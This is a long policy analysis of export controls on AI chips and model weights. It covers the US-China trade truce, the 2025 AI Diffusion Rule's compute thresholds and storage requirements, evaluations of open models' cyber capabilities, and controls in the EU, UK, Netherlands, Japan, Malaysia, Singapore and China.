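China matched the extension by prolonging its export waivers for certain critical minerals until January 10, 2027, along with its suspension of measures against 11 American companies on one blacklist and 16 on another, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) reports that China's tariff commission said its part of the extension would support a "relatively stable and predictable environment".

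Two months of stability is very little for anyone signing a supply contract. Unless BIS acts again, the rule returns on January 10. An exporter that wants to be ready has to research its customers' owners now, so it pays much of the cost of compliance before the rule is back in force.

### Bargaining chips and credibility

Supporters of the reversals argue that a control is useful partly because the President can trade it away. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the return of the H20 in July 2025 to a deal on rare earth magnets. When Congress considered a bill on chip licenses in January 2026, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post complaining that the bill would limit Trump's ability to position the United States against China, ArcaMax reported. On this view, a fixed rule would give up leverage for nothing. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026,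 also made a commercial argument for sales, maintaining that the US technology industry would do the country a disservice by conceding the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The ownership rule is the best evidence of bargaining over export controls. China objected to the rule, and the United States suspended it in an exchange in which China suspended its new controls on minerals. But China had announced those controls ten days after the rule, so the exchange may mostly have returned the United States to its position in September 2025. It also gave China reason to conclude that threatening mineral supplies works.

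The evidence from the H200 is weaker. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government blocked most of them, and it would be unlikely to give up much for a concession that it then declined to use. Beijing might have sought independence from American chips under any US policy. Still, Chinese officials have a good argument for buying domestic chips when an American supplier can lose its license from one quarter to the next.

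The reversals are also hard to defend on security grounds. The H200 has nearly seven times the performance of the H20, which the US government treated as too dangerous to sell freely in April 2025, and volume caps and laboratory tests don't make the chip less useful to a Chinese developer. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a January hearing warned that more American chips could supercharge Beijing's military ambitions. A week later, according to Roll Call (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2, with support from both parties, for the bill that Sacks opposed, which would direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for certain chips.

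The United States has asked allied governments to restrict their own companies' sales to China on security grounds. Those governments have to justify the lost sales at home, which becomes harder each time the United States treats a similar restriction as negotiable in trade talks. An ally that joins in also risks the United States reopening the Chinese market to American companies while the ally's own companies are still shut out.

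The latest change of direction was BIS's rule on remote access. It took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi held another summit, in Shenzhen, and followed divisions within the administration over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. As of early December, the truce had about five weeks left.

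## The 2025 control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office. The rule created ECCN 4E091, a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply, citing the 2018 Act's call for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules. It abandoned the rule just before that date, so no company ever had to comply with the control on weights.

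The text is still worth reading closely, because anyone who writes another general control on model weights will face the same problems.

### Counting to 10^26

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of a closed model if its training took 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS used computing power as a proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It saw no point in a lower threshold, because smaller models were already stored worldwide and foreign developers had similar ones.

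The entry shows how to count. In a simple network, running one piece of training data forward through the model takes two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to correct the parameters takes four more. For a language model the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words, so

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with one trillion parameters:

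- On 15 trillion tokens, 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25. The control does not apply.
- On 20 trillion tokens, 6 × 10^12 × 20 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^26. The control applies.

This model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion training tokens. A developer chooses the parameter count and the number of tokens before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether it will need a license. This makes the threshold about as clear as the one for chips, but the developer can just as easily plan to stop slightly below it.

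Outsiders can't classify a model from its advertised size, because the entry counts the operations required for training, and many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the threshold.

Later training also counts toward the threshold, so a developer could not stay below it by splitting training into stages. Collecting and curating data does not count.

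A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. BIS therefore added a special rule that applies when more than 10 percent of the training operations use unpublished data generated by a single model. The developer must then also count the operations that generated the data and, if the generating model's weights are unpublished, the operations used to train that model.

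A developer might use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a small model, a fifth of them on text generated by a closed model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is then at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the control covers the small model but not the closed one. If the developer cuts the share of operations on such text to 9 percent, the total falls to 2 × 10^25. If the closed model belongs to another company, the developer may be unable to calculate the total, since leading AI companies rarely disclose how much computing they use.

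### Open models and the models they release

BIS did not control models whose weights anyone can download. An American company could publish the weights of a model far above the threshold, which would make them available in China, but it would need a license to send the same weights to a bank in Poland without publishing them.

BIS had reasons for not controlling open weights beyond the general treatment of published software. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights help small research groups study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build some of the best translation software. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks.

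A company can also train an open model further and keep the result private. The entry left such a model uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. The preamble, the explanation printed before the binding text, gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25 instead. Suppose a company added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10^25, which would bring the total just above the threshold. If the reference amount is the open model's own training, the company would need a license under the preamble's figure but not under the entry's. An exporter who had read only the preamble would therefore have wrongly concluded that it needed a license.

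The exclusion for weaker closed models has a more serious flaw. BIS wanted to release any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the entry releases closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. It does not compare the two models themselves.

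Suppose that number is 3 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations then needs no export license, even if its developer's secret methods have made it much better than any open model. The preamble shows that BIS knew this could happen, since it credits closed developers with proprietary methods that get more from the same computing. If the number is only 5 × 10^25, because the best open model is very efficient, the exclusion exempts no models beyond those already below the threshold. Even a mediocre closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then need a license.

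To give exporters certainty, BIS specified that the threshold would not fall as training methods improved, so a model released from control would stay released. Exporters could rely on published guidance, technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or a classification by BIS.

### Weights made abroad

The control also applied to weights that a foreign company trained outside the United States, if it used advanced chips subject to the EAR. The foreign direct product rule brings almost all leading AI chips under the EAR. A French developer that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have had to follow American rules when it sent the weights to a customer in Switzerland, even though no American company took part in the sale.

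Later training on other chips would not have exempted the model from the control. The French developer could have avoided the control by publishing the weights, training with fewer than 10^26 operations or using chips outside US jurisdiction. BIS presumably did not want to encourage the last option.

### Who could receive the weights

Exporters needed a license for every destination, but License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) exempted many exports. It covered companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 listed partners. Ten of these were EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Such a company could receive weights anywhere except Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5 if it stored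 them securely. The exception did not cover a subsidiary whose ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners.

BIS would presume denial for everyone else. It explained that a single leak could be permanent, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights would keep the model's full abilities. The preamble is again inconsistent, because one passage describes a presumption of denial for every application for weights and another describes a presumption of approval for the listed partners. The regulation applies the presumption of denial only to companies from outside the list and does not specify how BIS would treat the others.

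The deemed export requirement did not apply to permanent employees of companies from the listed countries, so an American AI company could let a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff work with the weights without a license under this control. Requiring licenses for such employees would have disrupted most of the leading laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers.

None of this affected customers who used a model over the internet. A hospital in Warsaw could use an American model that way but could not easily get permission to run a copy on its own machines. Banks and ministries that have to keep their data in-house would have been most affected.

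### How the weights had to be stored

Anyone using the exception for weights had to keep them in a facility that met three sets of security conditions. BIS set a later deadline of January 15, 2026 for meeting those conditions.

The building and its computers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the standard US government security levels for unclassified cloud services, along with some extra controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The core server areas could not have windows. The site also needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

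The weights had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send out information, and then limit it to that speed. If a thief could extract the whole model in six months or less at the permitted speed, the connection had to be a narrow interface for a defined purpose, such as answering questions. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the stricter requirement began at

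2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 127 kilobytes per second,

which is slower than many home internet connections.

Operators also had to vet everyone with unescorted access and run a program to detect insider threats. They had to reject anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country. They could hire former employees of companies from those countries, but only with extra vetting.

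These conditions addressed theft much more directly than a license requirement, which hackers can ignore. But they applied only outside the United States. Storing a file on a server in California is not an export, so 4E091 imposed no new security duties on a developer that kept its weights in the country. The rule therefore did not cover security at the sites where American companies were likely to keep most copies.

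### Training in the cloud

A foreign company could also rent chips in the United States, train a model there and take the weights home. BIS dealt with this by adding "red flag 28" to its list of warning signs. If a customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries, a cloud provider that helped it train a model covered by 4E091 was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

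The preamble focuses on American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Giving weights to such a subsidiary inside the United States is not necessarily an export, but the subsidiary can easily send them to its parent. BIS warned that if it does, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

A red flag is weaker than a legal presumption, so it did not make the training an export or make the provider guilty if a customer lied. But BIS can infer knowledge from an ignored warning sign, so the provider could no longer rely comfortably on the 2009 opinion that it did not have to ask about nationality. Such customers would have been hard to miss, because 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours on an H100 running at 40 percent of peak speed. A provider would have had to question a handful of very large customers, much as Egan and Heim had proposed, instead of every foreign account.

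### The allies in the second tier

The rule also required a license to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world, and sorted countries into three groups. The 18 listed partners could still get chips fairly freely, and D:5 countries and Macau remained under the existing strict controls. All the others, including Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore, fell into a middle group. They could buy chips through several routes, which are easier to compare after converting total processing performance into H100s:

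| Route into a middle-group country | Limit, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Small orders under a license exception | 1,700 per company per year |
| Ordinary licenses | 50,000 for the whole country through 2027 |
| "National" validated end user, an approved data center owner | 100,000 per company per country by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| "Universal" validated end user, an approved owner from the US or a listed partner | 7 percent of the owner's AI computing power in any one country, 25 percent in all of them together |

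BIS set the limits for national validated end users to keep those users about a year behind the largest training clusters. The limit on ordinary licenses could double if a government gave the United States security assurances.

These limits alone did not keep a country from training a covered model. At 40 percent of peak speed, 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about two months, while the 1,700 available under the small-order exception would take nearly five years. But a validated end user needed permission from BIS to train a covered model in a middle-group country, or to rent chips for such training to a company headquartered in one.

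The published figures made planning easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that the three-year schedule was meant to "give predictability to industry", and that a public dashboard would show how much of each country's allocation remained. A Chinese company trying to buy an H200 in 2026 had no such information. However, BIS gave no figures for the years after the schedule ended in 2027, and ordinary licenses would generally last one year instead of four.

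Approval as a validated end user came with conditions that an ally might resent. An owner had to follow American restrictions on investing in China, even if it was not American, and show that it no longer depended on Chinese AI chips. A national validated end user had to report its customers twice a year and might lose its status if its government's arrangement with the United States ended.

The division was especially awkward for the European Union, where goods move freely between members. The seventeen members left off the list included Poland, Portugal and Austria. The exception would have let a German cloud company receive model weights at a data center in Warsaw, but not the chips to run them. On the day BIS released the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič issued a joint statement of concern, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States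 and not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits.

They had a good case about planning. Before the rule, a buyer in Poland generally needed no license for these chips. The rule gave exact numbers, but it did not explain why Poland's safeguards were worse than Italy's, or what Poland could do to join the first group. Its stated criteria were a government's measures against diversion and an environment that encourages companies to use advanced AI in ways that serve shared security interests, and a Polish official could not have worked out from these how far the country fell short.

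### Abandoned but still on the books

In May 2025, four months into the rule's three-year schedule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised to formally rescind it later. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

That was good news for companies in the middle group, but for eighteen months they had only an announcement to rely on. In early 2026 the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement for model weights, and the deadline for secure storage passed that January with nobody enforcing it. An announcement is easier to reverse than a regulation, so a careful lawyer could not have told the French developer in the earlier example that its weights were outside US control.

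On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the worldwide license requirement, along with the AI Diffusion Rule's other changes. The same document restricted remote access to chips, but its summary lists no new controls on model weights. In the meantime, BIS had used a letter to control the models of one named company.

An investor could hardly have planned around either version. As the compliance date approached, a new administration was deciding whether to keep the rule, and the public could comment until that date. As in the data center example, a company in the middle group had good reason to wait a few months. Waiting would have helped it in May, but the promise of a later rescission and the talk of a replacement gave it reason to keep waiting.

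### Whether training compute still tracks capability

BIS claimed that, for a fixed model design, more computation generally produces a better model. Developers still spend huge sums based on that belief. But a legal threshold has to work across models from different companies and years, whose designs and training methods differ.

DeepSeek's models show how large the differences can be. The company reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. A year later it released V3.2-Speciale, which builds on V3. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that this open-weight model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, and level with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, on many well-known reasoning tests. The model very probably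 stayed below the threshold, because reaching 10^26 operations would have required later training to multiply V3's total thirtyfold.

Reasoning tests measure only part of what a model can do, and a model trained mainly for reasoning will do better on them than on other tests. Still, the control would not have covered a closed model with the same scores and the same training. If BIS had lowered the threshold to cover such a model, the control would also have covered many weaker models that were trained less efficiently.

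The choice of tests also matters for the open-weight exclusion, which relied on "widely used benchmarks". These mostly measure general ability, whereas BIS was worried about weapons and cyberattacks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its 2.8-trillion-parameter open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes it as a near-frontier model with near-frontier prices. Running Kimi K3 through a broad set of tests cost $2,437, 29 percent less than running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was the slowest model in the comparison.

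Kimi K3 was much further behind on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the institute that was supposed to issue opinions under 4E091, tested the model before Moonshot had to release the weights. The main test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open model (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

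An exclusion based on general benchmarks could therefore exempt a closed model from the control even if it is much better than Kimi K3 at breaking into computers, as long as it is no better at ordinary tasks.

### What open models leave to control

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open model on a combined index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind.

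Later tests suggest that the gap has stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on breaking into simulated computer networks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three of the networks, it did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed model from June. Neither completed the hardest one. But according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

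A gap of a few months is compatible with the large difference in ExploitBench scores because closed models have been improving so fast. In April, only one model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models could break into a much better defended network where AISI had planted no way in.

The estimates warrant caution. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the evidence on long attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks, which AISI itself considers weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks. The estimates also start from a model's public release, but a developer has the weights before then, and the leading companies hold stronger models they haven't released. A thief could therefore gain a longer lead than the estimates suggest.

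Under the open-weight exclusion, BIS could therefore still have controlled the newest closed models, but each for only around half a year. Some parts of the rule were too slow for such a short period. A universal validated end user, for instance, had to notify BIS 180 days before receiving chips at a new data center. By the time the chips arrived, an open model might have caught up with the closed model the owner had planned to run there.

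Half a year can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities before attackers get a comparable model. But defenders also need access to the best models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* considers how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exemption, and whether a defender can keep sensitive evidence inside its own network. A company in Warsaw with its own copy of the weights would avoid many of these problems, but 4E091 would have made such a copy very hard to get.

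BIS could improve the design by lifting the control on a closed model once an open one matches it on tests of dangerous abilities, such as those that AISI and its American counterpart already run. Allies would know that most restrictions on a given model would probably end within a year, and an adversary would gain little when they did. Developers would have less certainty at the start, because a developer can calculate its training operations before it spends any money but can't know how well a model will hack until it has trained one.

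## Export controls and cloud rules in allied countries, Southeast Asia and China

France had no control comparable to ECCN 4E091, which would have covered weights that a French developer trained in France. Allied governments have mostly extended their export laws to chipmaking machines, quantum technology and some advanced chips, and have done little about trained models or rented computing. Malaysia and Singapore have focused on stopping American chips from passing through their territory to prohibited buyers. China proposed its own controls on AI models in October 2026.

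### How Russia can block the common list

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to keep a common list of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, when governments also wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. They agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995, with Russia as a member. Unlike COCOM members, who could veto one another's sales, Wassenaar members agree only on what belongs on the list, and each decides for itself whether to grant a license.

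The arrangement has 42 members and takes every decision by consensus. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that Russia has used its veto to block updates since invading Ukraine in 2022. Russia has also kept out new members. According to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), Russia is obstructing Montenegro's entry although the country meets all the conditions.

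The other members can't easily remove Russia, because it would have to vote for its own expulsion. According to an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024), Russia values its seat as a way to make sure the arrangement is "not directed against it". The members also hold only one plenary meeting a year, so updating controls on AI chips would be slow even without a veto.

Russia has not blocked every update to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members "updated and improved" the lists that year, and SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, also describes incremental updates. But Russia vetoed several additions, and SIPRI found that a growing number of states, and the EU, responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. They could do this fairly quickly because the members had already discussed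 the proposals.

Removing Russia would still leave a gap for AI chips, because Taiwan, which makes most of them, is not a member, and neither are Malaysia and Singapore.

### National lists and the EU's 2025 update

The Netherlands and Japan acted early because they make machines that advanced chip factories need. From September 1, 2023, the Dutch government required export licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023. The United States had pressed both governments to match its October 2022 controls.

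In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its license requirement to two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States had already claimed authority over some sales of these machines, so the main effect was that ASML applied for licenses in The Hague instead of Washington. Three months later, BIS exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and many other partners from a new foreign direct product rule. An ally can therefore regain some control over its companies' exports by adopting restrictions similar to American ones.

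A government could revoke a license without changing its published rules. ASML announced on January 1, 2024, that the Dutch government had partly revoked a license to ship two newer models of its lithography machines, affecting a few customers in China, although the published requirement had not changed.

Japan's list has continued to change, and some of the changes help exporters. A revision in November 2025 removed overlaps with other laws and added cases in which exporters need no license, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

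Because the Wassenaar proposals were blocked, some EU members adopted their own lists of emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. The lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so a company with factories in two of these countries may face different requirements for the same product.

The European Commission dealt with much of this by updating the EU's common list to include blocked items that member states supported. The updated list, the Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), applies directly in every member state. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* calls the additions a "500-series" of EU-only controls and expects the UK to follow. The additions cover quantum technology, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and several other fields. The University of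 Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gives field programmable logic devices, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, as an example of the advanced computing items.

The Commission adopted the update on September 8, 2025, and it took effect on November 15, the day after publication in the EU's official journal. The European Parliament and the member governments normally have two months to object to a measure of this kind, and exporters could read the text during that time. EU procedure therefore gives companies notice that American law does not require, but it also gave Chinese buyers the same ten weeks to place orders.

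### Model weights and rented chips in EU and UK law

The 2025 additions include no category for AI models, so whether model weights are controlled depends on general definitions that the EU and the UK both took from Wassenaar.

In these definitions, software is a collection of programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights fit this definition poorly because they are numbers, and a separate program contains the instructions for using them. Technology is the specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods, and it can take the form of tables, formulas or models. Weights seem closer to this definition, and BIS also classed them as technology, which is what the E in 4E091 stands for. But a chatbot's weights are not obviously needed to make or use any particular goods. A file that combines weights with the code to run them would be partly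 software.

Whether weights count as software or technology makes little difference to most exporters, because neither needs a license merely for being advanced. An item needs one only if it matches an entry on the control list or falls under a catch-all clause, which covers unlisted items intended for uses such as weapons of mass destruction. The EU regulation defines dual-use items as "items, including software and technology", so an authority could probably apply the catch-all to weights without deciding which they are. A French company would then need a license from the French authorities to send its weights to a customer it knew was designing nerve agents, but not to send them to a Swiss bank.

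EU law treats making controlled software or technology available electronically to someone outside the Union as an export. If weights were on the control list, giving a customer in Singapore a download link would be an export. Sending that customer answers from a model in Paris probably would not be, because the weights would stay in Paris, although the phrase "making available" leaves more legal doubt than the American opinion of 2014 did. UK law similarly controls electronic transfers of software and technology.

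Renting out chips does not count as exporting them under either system, because the chips stay where they are. A Chinese company might rent H100s in Frankfurt, train a model and download the weights. If the weights were controlled, the download could be an export of technology. But under EU law the exporter is the person who decides to send the file, which here is the customer in China. The German data center would not be the exporter, much like the American cloud provider in the 2009 opinion.

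These are interpretations of general wording, and each member state has its own licensing authority that applies the EU regulation. A European cloud company that wants certainty about a large foreign customer would have to ask its own authority, and could not assume that a neighboring country's authority would give the same answer.

### Malaysia and Singapore police diversion

Malaysia and Singapore want to keep buying AI chips and don't compete with the United States in that industry. Their main risk is that Washington will cut off their supply because of diversion, the passing of legally exported chips to prohibited users.

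On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. This came a week after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on chips for Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). The law firm Baker McKenzie links the measure to concern that traders were using Malaysia to get around American controls (*Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*).

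The ministry based its directive on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which was written as a catch-all for unlisted items that may be used for weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) describes the directive's purpose in the same terms. But most smuggled AI chips are probably used to train or run commercial models, so an exporter could argue that such a shipment has nothing to do with weapons.

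It is also unclear how many shipments need a permit. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reports a requirement for "all exports", but also a duty to notify the authorities 30 days in advance if an exporter suspects misuse. If the rule applies only when misuse is suspected, any exporter who claimed to have no suspicions could ship at once, whether or not the claim was true. The ministry was still considering adding the chips to its list of strategic items, which would remove most of this doubt.

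The permit requirement has a larger gap for cloud computing. It applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data center.

Singapore relied on ordinary criminal law. After an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips, police investigated companies that had sent the servers to Malaysia and possibly onward to an unknown destination. On February 27, 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud (Singapore Law Watch, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*) for allegedly lying to the server makers Dell and Super Micro about where the machines would end up. Prosecutors say the case involves $390 million of transactions (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025).

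In a fraud case, the court does not have to decide whether American export law applies in Singapore. The prosecution has to show that the buyers deceived the sellers, who ask about end users partly because US law makes them responsible for checking. Honest companies can predict how this rule applies to them, since lying to a supplier is a well-known risk. But the rule covers only buyers who lie, and enforcement is slow. The purchases dated from 2023 and 2024, and The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned* reports that the court adjourned the case until August 22, 2025 because police needed more time to get responses from abroad. Investigators had also found a close association between one of the accused and a nominee shareholder, who holds shares on someone else's behalf. Identity checks at a cloud provider could easily miss the same arrangement.

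Neither government can be sure that enforcement will protect its access to chips, because BIS can still add license requirements for particular countries at short notice, as it did for five in November 2026.

### China's controls on technology

One of China's two main export control systems, the Export Control Law of 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. Officials publish a catalog of the goods and technologies that need licenses. The catalog for 2026, the Ministry of Commerce's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), came out on December 31, 2025, and took effect the next day.

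A separate catalog, based on foreign trade law, bans or restricts exports of technology. In 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, a revision added algorithms that recommend content to individual users. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include its algorithm in a sale. The July 2025 revision was the catalog's fourth, according to *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO.

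The next revision matters much more for AI. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials were already consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on technology transfers. On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public had until November 15 to comment.

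China's proposal would ban exports of some AI technologies, including systems that write and mutate malicious code, and restrict others, such as AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that China could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not be exported, and those trained on "important data" would be restricted whatever their size.

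A parameter count is even easier to check than the American count of training operations, but it measures something different. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters that uses all of them on every token, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes

6 × 1.9 × 10^12 × 20 × 10^12 ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations.

That is more than twice the threshold in 4E091, yet the model is below the Chinese size limit. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 100 billion at a time would be above the Chinese limit from the start, but would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the American one. The capability test could cover a strong model with just under 2 trillion parameters, but it would make the rule somewhat less clear.

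The ministry was more precise about what counts as an export. In an interview published as CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its spokesperson went through the usual ways of offering a restricted model abroad:

| How a foreign customer gets the model | Treatment under the Chinese proposal |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export of the model's technology |
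| As a lightweight version on the customer's own device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Running on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but eligible for an automatic license |
| Other local deployment abroad | Export that needs a license |
| As newly published weights | Export, but eligible for an automatic license |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

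A developer in Europe would have trouble finding an equally direct answer about European law. The Chinese proposal would require the developer of a restricted model to apply for a license before publishing it, whereas 4E091 did not restrict publication. The ministry promises almost immediate approval.

If the ministry slowed these approvals, it would affect people far outside China. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a hospital in Warsaw that can't get a copy of an American model may depend on them. The exclusion in 4E091 also depended on the best open model, so the ministry's decisions could have affected how long an American model stayed under export control.

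### Registration before the rules are final

From October 16, anyone exporting a technology in China's draft catalog had to register first, including for exports already under way. The requirement lasts until the revised catalog takes effect. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered, and give the ministry the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

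Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The October 16 announcement describes registration as a way to submit information and doesn't mention such rights. If the post was right, registration works partly as a permit, and a company can't tell from the published text what would lead to a refusal.

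Companies must also register when the owner or actual controller of Chinese technology becomes a foreign entity. A founder who moves a startup's ownership to Singapore could therefore need to register even if no files leave China. The commerce ministry had already said in January 2026 that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China that had relocated to Singapore, complied with rules including those on technology exports. The October announcement does not list an engineer taking a job abroad as a case that requires registration, though the ministry can add cases by notice.

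### Notice, precision and frequency of change

| Regime | Notice | Precision | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | About ten weeks from adoption in 2025 | Technical limits for most items, nothing specific on weights | Roughly yearly |
| UK | A few weeks for its national controls of April 2024 | Similar to the EU | Follows the EU and its own national list |
| Netherlands | Two months in 2023, one day in 2024 | Technical limits that identify particular machines | Three rounds from 2023 to 2025 |
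| Japan | Nearly four months in 2023 | Specific types of equipment | Several since 2023 |
| Malaysia | None | Unclear whether all shipments need a permit | New in 2025 |
| Singapore (fraud cases) | No new rule | Clear ban on deceiving suppliers | None |
| China (technology catalog) | A month to comment, but registration at once | Clear on size and access, vague on capability and data | Four revisions by July 2025, a fifth proposed |

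The Dutch government has given very different amounts of notice for similar export controls. An urgent change aimed at machines that buyers could order quickly took effect overnight, while a later one on measuring and inspection equipment was announced in January 2025 and took effect in April.

### Would a common allied list help?

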